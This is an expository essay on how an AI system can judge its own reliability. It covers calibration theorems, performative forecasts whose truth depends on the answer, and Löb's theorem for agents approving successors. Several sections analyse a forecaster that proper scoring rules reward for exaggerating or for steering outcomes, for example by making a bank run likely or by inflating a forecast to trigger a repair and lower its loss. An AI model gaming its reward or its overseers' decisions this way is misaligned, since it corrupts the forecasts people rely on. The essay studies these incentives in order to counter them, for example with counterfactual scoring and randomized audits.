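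The system does no better if it grades its verdicts by its own credences. If it is 80% confident in each of the 200 verdicts, it will expect 160 to be right, so its confidence will look perfectly calibrated however many are actually right.

Grading a model's answers with a second run of the same model is a weak check, because the two runs tend to make the same mistakes. If each is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors correlate at 0.9, the second run will mark 95% of the first run's answers correct, compared with 52% if their errors were independent.

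Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen blamed theories that let a source justify beliefs before the agent has any reason to think the source reliable. Rejecting those theories blocks Roxanne's reasoning, but it makes it hard to see how an agent could start learning, since checking one source means relying on another. Jonathan Weisberg proposed banning the reasoning itself. Roughly, if an agent infers some claims from its data, it can't use those claims to support a further conclusion that the data alone don't make probable.

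Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a blanket ban on bootstrapping goes too far and modest restrictions are enough. They draw these restrictions from an older debate in the philosophy of science, in which Clark Glymour required that a test of a hypothesis be able to count against it. Juan Comesaña and Carolina Sartorio argue that the mistake comes earlier in the reasoning, when the bootstrapper bases at least one belief on evidence that doesn't support it. Wielenberg (2015), in *Difference-Making and Easy Knowledge*, argues against this diagnosis.

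Calibration can prevent an agent from building a good track record by grading itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable, but who builds an excellent record by marking his diagnoses according to how confident he is in them. If he had taken that evidence into account each time, he would never have been confident enough to give himself those marks. It is less clear that calibration stops an agent with no evidence at all about its reliability, such as a newly trained model, from doing the same.

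Glymour's requirement that a check could have failed isn't enough for an AI system. It rules out the perfect score, which could not have been lower, but it allows a second run to mark the first, since the two runs could have disagreed. A useful check must also be more likely to fail a wrong answer than a right one, and the size of that difference determines how much weight a pass deserves.

Running the program can provide a check of this kind, as can a person who finds the fault without seeing the system's verdict. The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a test gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the system was right. If the system's accuracy is $a$, the two will agree with probability

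$$0.9a + 0.1(1 - a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.$$

Agreement on 116 of 200 programs is a rate of 0.58, which gives an accuracy of 0.6 after correcting for the test's own errors. The test's error rate must come from somewhere other than its agreement with the system, or the reasoning is circular again. The assessor should also choose the programs to check at random, since a system that picks its own examples may pick the easy ones. To find out whether a system is marking its own work, an assessor can add some answers known to be wrong to its history. If the system's estimate of its accuracy doesn't fall, the estimate doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct.

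### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

The system that marked itself by its own credences made no arithmetic error. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that every coherent forecaster must judge itself similarly, giving probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. His forecaster gives a probability each day for an event such as rain, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. All its forecasts come from a single probability function, conditionalized on everything it has seen.

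1. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for day $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever has happened before, the forecaster expects the error $Y_i - p_i$ to be zero on average, because $p_i$ is its own credence in rain.
2. Pick out a set of days to test, such as those with forecasts close to 0.8. The choice of each day may use anything known beforehand, but not that day's outcome. Divide the error on the $n$th chosen day by $n$ and add it to a running total.
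3. The forecaster never expects the total to go up or down. Each error has a variance of at most ¼, so the variance of the total is at most ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A total with these two properties settles down to a limit with probability 1.
4. By a standard result called Kronecker's lemma, if that total settles down, the plain average of the errors goes to zero. The frequency of rain on the chosen days therefore approaches the average forecast, as long as the chosen days never run out.

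The probability of 1 in this theorem is the probability the forecaster assigns. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered days. This person is coherent, and so must be certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within a few days.

The theorem makes recalibration look incoherent. Suppose a coherent forecaster learns each outcome as it goes. It must then assign a probability of less than one in ten billion to at most 120 of 200 events with forecasts of 0.8 happening. If that happens anyway and it still gives 0.8 to the next event, it can't lower that number because of the bad record, which it has already taken into account. Dawid found this hard to accept. He thought a forecaster should treat its own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical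 program, and change or replace them if they keep failing. He admitted that this is incoherent and not guaranteed to improve the forecasts. Kadane replied that a forecaster who had really specified its probability function would already have decided how to respond to every possible record, so it would have no reason to change anything.

The conflict disappears if the forecaster doesn't learn the outcomes along the way. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider exchangeable events, whose order makes no difference to the forecaster's probabilities. Without feedback, a forecaster expects to be well calibrated on such events if and only if it views them as independent.

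Suppose a system has 0.5 credence that its verdicts of a certain kind are always right and 0.5 that they are right 60% of the time. It gives 200 such verdicts without getting any of the results. Its credence in each is 0.8, although it gives no credence to a long-run frequency of 80%. If it then gets the results and 120 were right, it can rule out that such verdicts always are, and ordinary conditionalization lowers its credence in the next one to 0.6. Many deployed models never get feedback on which of their answers were right, so they are closer to this system before it gets its results than to Dawid's forecaster.

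Even with feedback, a developer can treat the printed 0.8 as an instrument reading rather than the system's credence, and apply the correction outside the model. Dawid thought people should treat a statistical program this way. The credence that guides decisions is then 0.6, and the developer hasn't given two credences to the same claim.

### Why no fixed rule is always calibrated

Dawid thought it doubtful, but possible, that some coherent forecaster could correct itself well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. For any rule that turns past outcomes into a forecast, he constructed a way for the weather to defeat it. Whenever the forecast is some number $x$, the weather makes it rain with a different probability $f(x)$, where

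$$f(x) = x + \tfrac12 \ \text{ if } x \le \tfrac12, \qquad f(x) = 1 - x \ \text{ if } x > \tfrac12.$$

Rain then follows forecasts of 0.3 about 80% of the time and forecasts of 0.8 about 20% of the time. The rule can't correct this mismatch by adjusting its forecasts, because the weather depends on whatever forecast it gives.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) describes a simpler opponent that uses no randomness. It makes snow fall on exactly the days when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5, so the forecasts are off by at least 0.5 on average either on those days or on the rest. Similarly, suppose a system has to predict, before seeing the code, whether the next program in a queue will have a fault. Anyone with a copy of the system can work out its prediction and submit a program that makes it wrong.

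Dawid's and Oakes's theorems are compatible. Sequences that defeat the forecaster exist, but the forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot argues that they aren't rare in another sense. Suppose two players take turns adding as many days as they like to a weather record, one trying to preserve the forecaster's calibration and the other trying to ruin it. The second can always win by adding enough bad days on each turn to bring back an average error of at least 0.25 in one of the two groups. In topology, this makes failure typical. Belot concludes that it's odd for a standard of rationality to require certainty of success at a task where failure is typical. But "typical" in this sense isn't a frequency, and these results don't imply that a real system reading code will usually be miscalibrated.

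### Escaping by randomizing

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibration by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Hart (2015) gives a short argument for this.

1. Limit the forecasts to a finite list, such as 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and limit the number of days. Forecasting is then a finite game between the forecaster and someone who controls the weather, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.
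2. If the forecaster knew the other player's strategy, including any randomizing, it could work out the probability of rain each day and announce the nearest number on the list. Over enough days it would be nearly calibrated.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to games of this kind. If the forecaster can do well against every strategy it knows, it also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well on average against strategies it doesn't know.

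*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster 1999) gives a method that needs very little randomness, because it only randomizes between two forecasts very close to each other. If a forecaster picks between 0.49 and 0.51 by tossing a coin, an opponent who must act before the toss can't arrange for snow on exactly the days when the forecast is 0.49. But Belot points out that an opponent who sees each day's forecast before acting still wins.

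Good calibration is weak evidence that a system understands what it is judging. The randomized method guarantees calibration using only past forecasts and outcomes, so a system could use it to give calibrated probabilities of a fault without reading the code. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is also calibrated. An assessor also has to check whether the system gives higher fault probabilities to the programs that turn out to have faults.

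### What a system can use as evidence of its reliability

Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent system that gets feedback must expect to be calibrated however bad its forecasts are, so it can't use that expectation to judge its reliability. It can't rely on its design either, because Oakes's result shows that any fixed forecasting rule fails in some environments. Foster and Vohra's randomized method guarantees calibration in every environment where the outcome can't depend on the random draw, but only because calibration doesn't require the forecasts to be informative.

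A system therefore needs a record of outcomes on questions similar to the ones it now faces, settled by something other than its own judgment. It must still assume that the next questions will resemble the last ones, which no record can establish by itself. Dawid's test sets are a practical way to look for calibration errors. Before learning the outcomes, an assessor chooses groups of answers, such as all answers of 0.8 about C programs or all answers given straight after a mistake. The assessor then compares the average forecast in each group with the observed frequency. A gap in one group shows where the correction needs changing, even if the overall figures look fine.

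## Answering questions whose truth depends on the answer

Suppose the system in the program case is asked how likely the program is to crash tonight, and the developers repair the program whenever the answer is 0.5 or higher. Programs like this one crash 90% of the time without the repair and 10% with it. If the system answers 0.9, the developers make the repair and the right answer becomes 0.1, but if it answers 0.1, they leave the program alone and the right answer becomes 0.9. More data about crashes wouldn't help, because the system already has the crash rates for both versions.

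### Finding a credence that stays correct

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a claim $A$ is true if the system's credence in $A$ is $x$. A fixed-point credence is an $x$ for which $f(x) = x$, so it matches the probability that results from holding it. Reaber argues in *Rational Feedback* that an agent that knows both $f$ and its own credence must have a fixed-point credence to be rational. If its credence is $c$, it can be certain that the chance of $A$ is $f(c)$. By the Principal Principle, it should match its credence to that chance, so $c = f(c)$. The same test works for a printed answer if $x$ is the number people read.

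Some questions have exactly one fixed point, meaning one credence that equals the chance it produces. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, discusses an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If Alice's credence that she will be promoted is $x$, her chance of promotion is $1 - x$, so the only fixed point is 0.5.

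Other questions have no fixed point. Let $A$ be the sentence "the system's credence in $A$ is below 0.5". Then $f(x)$ is 1 for every $x$ below 0.5 and 0 for every other $x$, so no credence is correct. The developers' repair rule follows the same pattern, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0. The forecaster in Oakes's weather example also had no fixed point.

A continuous $f$ always has a fixed point. The difference $f(x) - x$ can't be negative at $x = 0$ or positive at $x = 1$, so if it changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere. If $f$ has a step, the difference can skip over zero, as it does under the repair rule, where it drops from about +0.4 just below $x = 0.5$ to −0.4 at 0.5. The economist Herbert Simon used the continuity argument in 1954 to argue that public election forecasts can be accurate, on the grounds that voters' reactions to a forecast will normally vary smoothly.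 The developers could create a fixed point by repairing the program with probability $x$. Then $f(x) = 0.9 - 0.8x$, and an answer of 0.5 would be correct.

Reaber suggests that real cases may be continuous because nobody can measure a person's credence exactly. This is less reassuring for an AI system, since a script can compare a printed 0.50 with a threshold exactly. Imprecise measurement doesn't remove every problem for people either. In one of Reaber's examples, someone will ask you later whether your credence in $A$ at a certain moment was more likely above ½ or not. The chance of $A$ will be about 0.9 if you say it wasn't, and about 0.1 if you say it was or avoid the question. If you plan to answer truthfully, you can't settle on a high or low credence, because you can foresee that your report will make it wrong.

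When there are several fixed points, accuracy alone doesn't settle which to choose. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and the probability of a bank run is

$$f(x) = x - \tfrac32\,(x - 0.1)(x - 0.6)(x - 0.9).$$

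Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct if published. If the newspaper published 0.9 about many such banks, 90% of them would suffer runs. Its record would look perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check couldn't detect that publishing 0.1 would have been just as accurate and prevented most of the runs.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may pick a fixed point. David Velleman has defended something close to this, while his critics insist that a rational belief must respond to evidence. Reaber leans towards Velleman, partly because it is hard to see how the critics' rule would protect accuracy or reliability. In Reaber's example, a king executes each prisoner with a chance equal to his advisor's credence that the king will, so every credence is a fixed point. An advisor who got used to the arrangement might come to see forming the belief as deciding the prisoner's fate.

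### Believing that one's own beliefs are wrong

The system counts as an anti-expert about tonight's run if its credence in a crash is at least 0.5 and there is no crash, or if its credence is below 0.5 and there is one. If the developers could read its credence directly and applied their repair rule to that credence, the system would have a 90% chance of being an anti-expert whatever it believed.

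A coherent system that knows its own credences can't believe that it is an anti-expert about whether there will be a crash. If its credence in a crash is 0.7, it is an anti-expert only if there is no crash, so its credence that it is one must be 0.3. If its credence in a crash is 0.2, it is an anti-expert only if there is a crash, so its credence that it is one must be 0.2. It can never be more than 50% confident that it is an anti-expert. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove similar limits on how mistaken an agent can reasonably think it is. They also distinguish a faculty that is merely unreliable from one that tends to be wrong, and argue that the two call for very different responses. They advise an agent with evidence of anti-expertise to revise its beliefs until it no longer considers itself an anti-expert.

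The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives the agent no reason to change its current beliefs, since it thinks only its past self was an anti-expert. The objection has less force for a system reading a stored output. If its first verdicts on C programs are wrong 70% of the time, it has good reason to reverse them in its final answers. But reversing the verdict doesn't help under the repair rule, because the developers react to the final answer.

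Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people can become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. Real agents may also avoid the limit because they don't know their own credences perfectly. Suppose the system's credence in a crash is 0.5, but it is unsure whether that credence is below the developers' threshold and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Its expected chance of a crash is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches its credence, and it can coherently be 90% confident that it is an anti-expert. It could no longer do so once it learned which side of the threshold its credence was on. Reaber also doubts that an agent could arrange to be ignorant in exactly the right way.

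### Caie's conflict between coherence and self-knowledge

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie argued that a rational agent may have incoherent credences, using the sentence $A$, "the system's credence in $A$ is below 0.5". Bowen sets out Caie's argument, which assumes only modest self-knowledge. The system must be more than 50% confident that its credence in $A$ is on whichever side of 0.5 it is actually on.

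1. Suppose the system's credence in $A$ is below 0.5. By self-knowledge, it is more than 50% confident that its credence in $A$ is below 0.5. But that is just what $A$ says, so its credence in $A$ is above 0.5, which is a contradiction.
2. Its credence in $A$ must therefore be at least 0.5. By self-knowledge, it is more than 50% confident of this, and so more than 50% confident that $A$ is false.
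3. Its credences in $A$ and in not-$A$ then sum to more than 1.

A coherent system has to be wrong or unsure about itself instead. If its credence in $A$ is 0.7, for example, it is 70% confident that its credence in $A$ is below 0.5. Caie would rather give up coherence, because he finds it implausible that rationality could require an agent to be ignorant of its own beliefs.

He also argues that accuracy favors incoherence here. Let $a$ be the system's credence in $A$ and $b$ its credence in not-$A$, and measure inaccuracy by total squared error. If $a$ is at least 0.5, then $A$ is false and the error is $a^2 + (1 - b)^2$. This is lowest at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, where it equals 0.25. If $a$ is below 0.5, then $A$ is true and the error is $(1 - a)^2 + b^2$, which is always more than 0.25. The most accurate credences are therefore 0.5 and 1, which sum to 1.5. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and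 0.5, has twice the error.

Accuracy arguments normally support coherence, so this result is awkward for people who rely on them. Catrin Campbell-Moore replied that Caie's way of measuring accuracy is incompatible with his requirement of self-knowledge and gives undesirable results when applied to Dutch books. Betting is a poor guide to which credence in $A$ is best, because a system with a credence of 0.5 or more would buy a ticket on $A$ that is bound to lose, and a system with a lower credence would sell one that is bound to win.

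One of Greaves's cases shows what can go wrong when an agent chooses beliefs for the accuracy they bring about. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence that the first child is there is $x$, each of them will come out with chance $1 - 0.5x$. If she believes her eyes, $x$ is 1 and each of the ten is equally likely to come out or stay in. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, for an expected total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could become certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out. She could then be right about all ten and wrong only about the first child, for a total error of 1.

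By that measure, Emily should deny what she can plainly see. If we change the example so that the false belief is about her own credences, maximizing accuracy conflicts with self-knowledge too. Training a system on its total score across many forecasts could create the same incentive if one forecast affects the outcomes of the others.

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein respond that an agent should judge its credences only by how well they fit the world, not by what they cause, so Emily should believe that the child is there. This handles the bribe well, but it doesn't give the system a stable credence in Caie's sentence, because any precise credence it adopts fits badly with the resulting truth value.

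Bowen's solution is to suspend judgment about $A$, which she represents with imprecise credences, meaning a set of credences instead of a single number. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* similarly finds indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves in some of these cases. But Bowen acknowledges that one can write a new sentence about the set itself, and she proposes a further kind of indeterminacy to deal with it. Reaber objects that an agent who knows how $f$ treats its imprecise credence can work out the exact chance of $A$, and imprecision seems least justified when the chance is known. An interval also wouldn't help the developers much. They must still decide whether to repair the program, and any sharp rule for turning intervals into repairs could bring the problem back. (A logical inductor, a kind of idealised reasoner covered later, gives sentences like Caie's a probability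 very close to the threshold.)

### Where Reflection and Total Trust fail

Suppose the system wants to defer to tomorrow's credence in $A$, and that this credence is evidence about $A$ only through its effect on $A$. Given that tomorrow's credence will be $x$, today's credence in $A$ should be $f(x)$, but Reflection requires it to be $x$. The system can therefore satisfy Reflection about $A$ only if it is sure that tomorrow's credence will be a fixed point of $f$.

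If $A$ is the claim that the system's credence in $A$ tomorrow will be below 0.5, Reflection fails at every value of that credence. Given a later credence of 0.3, the system should be certain now that $A$ is true, and given a later credence of 0.7, it should be certain that $A$ is false. The derivation of Reflection fails at its first step, which is that an agent that learns $E_i$ will end with the credence $P_0(A \mid E_i)$. If the system were certain of this, it could work out from $E_i$ what its later credence would be, and therefore whether $A$ is true. $P_0(A \mid E_i)$ would then have to be 1 or 0, but a later credence of 1 makes $A$ false and a later credence of 0 makes it true. So no coherent system can be certain that it will conditionalize in this case.

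Total Trust fails too. Given that tomorrow's credence in $A$ will be at least 0.5, today's credence should be 0, but Total Trust requires at least 0.5. If the system is sure that tomorrow's credence will be below 0.5, the mirror-image condition fails instead. For example, given that tomorrow's credence will be at most 0.4, today's should be 1, but Total Trust allows at most 0.4. The system should therefore refuse to let its later self bet on $A$, though it may still trust its later self on questions that tomorrow's credence doesn't affect.

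New Reflection still holds, but only because both selves know whether $A$ is true once they know the later credence, which is also how the anti-expert satisfied it earlier.

Self-fulfilling credences can be easier to trust. Suppose tomorrow's credence in $A$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the chance of $A$ will be 0.2 if the credence is 0.3 and 0.8 if it is 0.7. Neither credence is a fixed point, so Reflection fails. But Total Trust about $A$ holds, because today's credence is 0.5 and the chance is at least 0.7 when the later credence is 0.7 and at most 0.3 when it is 0.3.

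### Why scoring for accuracy can reward a wrong forecast

Developers often train or reward forecasters with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, because these rules normally reward honest reports. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes forecasts don't affect outcomes, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Forecasts that do affect outcomes are called performative.

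Suppose that publishing a forecast of $x$ makes the probability of an event $f(x) = 0.2 + 0.7x$. Solving $x = 0.2 + 0.7x$ gives a single fixed point of 2/3. The expected Brier loss is

$$L(x) = f(x)(1 - x)^2 + (1 - f(x))\,x^2 = 0.2 + 0.3x - 0.4x^2.$$

This curve bends downwards, so its lowest value between 0 and 1 is at one of the ends. The loss is 0.2 at 0 and 0.1 at 1, compared with 0.222 at the fixed point. A system that minimizes its expected loss will therefore report 1, and the true probability will be 0.9. Even a forecast of 0, which is wrong by 0.2, scores better than the accurate forecast of 2/3.

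Rewriting the loss shows what the system gains:

$$L(x) = (x - f(x))^2 + f(x)(1 - f(x)).$$

The first term is the forecast's inaccuracy and the second is the unpredictability of the event. At the fixed point, the forecast is perfectly accurate but the event is hard to predict, so the loss is 0 + 0.222. Reporting 1 raises the inaccuracy to 0.01 but reduces the unpredictability to 0.09, for a lower total loss of 0.10. The system is therefore rewarded for making the world easier to predict.

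A weaker influence produces a smaller error of the same kind. If $f$ has slope $\alpha$ and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$x - f(x) = \alpha\,(x - \tfrac12).$$

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the system exaggerates, reporting a probability further from ½ than the true one. For example, if reporting $x$ makes the true probability $f(x) = 0.6 + 0.2x$, the fixed point is 0.75, but the best report is about 0.83, which makes the true probability about 0.77.

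Changing the scoring rule is only a partial solution. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is some $f$ with a unique fixed point that isn't the best report. If $f$ is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes under a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The average Euclidean distance between the reported and true distributions was 0.10.

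For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small, provided the steepness of $f$ has a known limit. These rules penalize some errors far more than others, so a model trained on one might predict probabilities near ⅔ much better than those near ½. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every $f$ within such a limit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that his analysis covers only particular forms of $f$.

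### Choosing a policy for these questions

Declining to answer makes sense when no answer would be accurate. Under the repair rule, if the developers do nothing without a forecast, the system can stay silent and privately have a correct credence of 0.9 that the program will crash. But silence leaves a program that needs repair unrepaired, and if the developers learn that the system goes silent only about risky programs, they may start treating silence as a warning. Silence doesn't help if the developers can read the system's credence from its internal states.

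If a fixed point exists, the system can report it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that lead to fixed points by changing what the forecaster optimizes. The forecaster takes the current probability of the event as given and matches it, rather than choosing the forecast and its effects together, then repeats this after the probability changes. With $f(x) = 0.2 + 0.7x$, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.55, then 0.585, then about 0.61, and approaches 2/3. Correcting published forecasts from their track record works in much the same way, with the correction always one step behind. Under the repair rule, the same procedure would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

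When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the system reaches. In the bank example, repeated correction takes any first forecast below 0.6 towards 0.1 and any above 0.6 towards 0.9. A system that corrects its forecast this way at least isn't choosing it to achieve a goal. A system that directly minimized its Brier loss here would forecast a bank run with certainty and so make one about 95% likely. Someone could instruct the system to report the least harmful fixed point, but it would then be using its forecasts to steer events, and its users should know that.

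Tossing a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, as in the snow example, helps only if the developers have to decide on the repair before they see the number. If they see it first, the program crashes 90% of the time after an answer of 0.49 and 10% of the time after 0.51. The overall crash rate of 50% matches the average forecast, but each forecast is off by about 0.4.

Developers can also prevent the forecast from affecting the outcome it is scored on. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke have proposed asking a system to predict a counterfactual world that it can't influence. For example, developers could pick one night in ten at random, without telling the system which, and run the program without anyone reading the forecast. If they score the system only on those nights, its best answer is always 0.9. On the other nights they read that answer, make the repair and reduce the risk to 0.1.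 The forecast is correct about what would have happened if nobody had read it, which is what the developers need to know. The drawback is that the program runs unrepaired on one night in ten. A bank's customers also couldn't use this method to learn how likely a run is after the newspaper publishes its forecast.

Another option is to ask for two forecasts, one for each decision: 0.9 if the developers leave the program alone and 0.1 if they repair it. Neither probability depends on the system's answer, so the missing fixed point is no longer a problem. The system can still have an incentive to mislead, because the developers only observe the result of the decision they make. Suppose a different program has a 50% chance of crashing if left alone and a 10% chance if repaired, and the developers will repair it only if the first forecast is at least 0.6. Honest forecasts would leave the program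 unrepaired, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Raising the first forecast to 0.6 would get the program repaired and reduce the expected loss to 0.09. The developers can remove this incentive by sometimes choosing at random, as long as both decisions always have some chance and they divide each score by the probability of the decision they took. Both forecasts then count equally on average, whatever the system says.

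Such random choices also let an assessor measure the system's influence. If programs crash 90% of the time when nobody reads the forecast and 10% of the time when the developers read it, the forecast is changing the outcome, so the crash rate after publication doesn't show whether the warning was right.

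## What a system cannot prove about its own reliability

Suppose the developers give the system a proof engine, which derives statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules, and the system answers "no fault" only if the engine has proved that the program never crashes. The engine's conclusions must be true if its axioms are true and its rules are valid, so a proof seems to need no track record. The system might therefore adopt proof-theoretic reflection for its own engine, the principle that whatever the engine proves is true. But the engine can't prove this principle about itself if it is consistent and can do enough arithmetic.

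### Three limits on formal theories

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers. Gödel numbered every statement and every proof, which turns the claim "there is a proof of $A$" into a claim about numbers. A theory of arithmetic can therefore express claims about what it proves. "The theory proves $A$" is usually written $\Box A$. Statements can also refer to themselves. The diagonal lemma shows that for any property the theory can express, there is a statement that the theory proves equivalent to "this very statement has that property".

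Tarski's theorem of 1936 is that such a theory can't express truth. If it could, the diagonal lemma would supply a statement equivalent to "this statement is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't.

The theory can express provability, though not truth, so it can also express its own consistency, the claim that it proves no contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 is that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove this claim about itself. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out that such a proof would be no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The proof would be as uninformative as the perfect score of the system that graded its verdicts against its own beliefs. A more important consequence of the theorem is that no weaker theory can prove the original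 theory's consistency either.

In 1955, Martin Löb answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a statement that asserts its own provability. His result, Löb's theorem, is that if a theory proves "if $A$ is provable, then $A$", it also proves $A$.

### A proof of Löb's theorem

The proof resembles a joke argument for Santa Claus. Let $S$ be the sentence "if $S$ is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose $S$ is true. Then what it says holds, and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have just shown that if $S$ is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is $S$ itself, so $S$ is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true", which the theory can't express, with "provable", which it can. It needs three facts about provability:

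- If the theory proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$.
- The theory proves that if $A \to B$ and $A$ are both provable, so is $B$.
- The theory proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$, meaning that if $A$ is provable, then it is provable that $A$ is provable.

Now suppose the theory proves $\Box A \to A$. The diagonal lemma gives a statement $S$ that the theory proves equivalent to $\Box S \to A$, or "if this statement is provable, then $A$".

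1. The theory proves $S \to (\Box S \to A)$, which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first fact, it proves that this implication is provable. Applying the second fact twice then gives $\Box S \to (\Box\Box S \to \Box A)$.
3. The third fact gives $\Box S \to \Box\Box S$, so the theory proves $\Box S \to \Box A$.
4. We assumed that it proves $\Box A \to A$, so it also proves $\Box S \to A$.
5. But $\Box S \to A$ is equivalent to $S$, so the theory has proved $S$.
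6. By the first fact, it proves $\Box S$.
7. From steps 4 and 6, it proves $A$.

Gödel's theorem follows if $A$ is "0 = 1". The theory can refute 0 = 1, so "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the theory's consistency. A theory that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1.

Let $A$ be the statement "this program never crashes". If the proof engine could prove "if this engine proves $A$, then $A$ is true", it would also prove $A$. If it could prove the same conditional for every program, it would prove that each one never crashes, including programs that do crash.

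### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) traces the consequences for AI to a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They ask whether an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action meets some standard would keep its own design if it could change it.

Suppose an agent deploys a software patch if and only if it finds a proof, in a theory $T$, that the patch is safe. It is considering handing the job to a faster copy that uses the same rule and the same theory.

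1. The agent will hand over the job only if it can prove in $T$ that every patch the copy deploys will be safe.
2. It doesn't know which proofs the copy will find. All it has to go on is the copy's rule, so for every patch it needs to prove "if $T$ proves that this patch is safe, then it is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that every patch is safe, including one that deletes the developers' database.
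4. So if $T$ proves only truths, the agent can't approve the copy.

The same reasoning prevents the agent from approving its later self. To decide today whether to let its later self handle tomorrow's patches, it needs the same conditional about the proofs it will find tomorrow.

The agent could avoid the problem by checking each of the copy's proofs itself, but it would then gain little from having a copy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires a good account of trust to cover cases where the agent can't predict what its successor will do.

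Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. With a fixed limit, the agent could check every possible proof up to that length to establish that none leads to a bad patch, but it would have to do the copy's entire search in advance. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so the difficulty applies to real machines too.

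*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* raises the same problem with an agent choosing between a deduction engine and a random one. Suppose the deduction engine's output is that opening box A will earn the agent a nickel and opening box B will kill it. To show that the engine is worth using, the agent seems to need the claim "if my engine says that A is better, then A is better". By Löb's theorem, an engine that could prove this would prove that A is better whatever was in the boxes. A reader of the post objected that the agent doesn't need this claim, because it can deduce that guessing would make its choices random. That may be enough to reject guessing, but it doesn't establish that the engine's answers will be right.

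### The descending chain

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because $T_3$ includes the assumption that whatever $T_2$ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. The last agent can approve only a successor whose theory is weaker than Peano arithmetic.

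Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before. For example, the agent with $T_2$ can prove that $T_1$ is consistent, but its successor can't. Starting with a stronger theory only delays the descent to $T_0$. Suppose the first agent uses a theory that combines $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and all the later ones. This theory proves that each of them is consistent but can't prove its own consistency, so the first successor has to use some particular $T_n$, and only $n$ more approvals lead down to $T_0$.

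A person who is convinced that $T_0$ proves only truths has good reason to accept $T_1$ as well, then $T_2$, and so on. An agent that acts only on proofs can't extend its theory this way, because it would first need to prove that the new assumption is safe, and its current theory doesn't prove that.

### What the theorems exclude

The theorems show that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. It also can't prove "if this theory proves $A$, then $A$" unless it also proves $A$. An agent that relies on such a theory therefore can't prove that an equally strong successor will be right about questions the agent hasn't settled itself.

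The agent can still use the proofs it finds. Once its engine has proved that a program never crashes, the agent can assert that the program never crashes. If the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent can also safely follow a rule that takes it from a proof of $\Box A$ to $A$, because a sound theory that proves "$A$ is provable" also proves $A$. Löb's theorem concerns the conditional $\Box A \to A$, which the theory could use before it had proved $\Box A$, as in step 4 of the proof.

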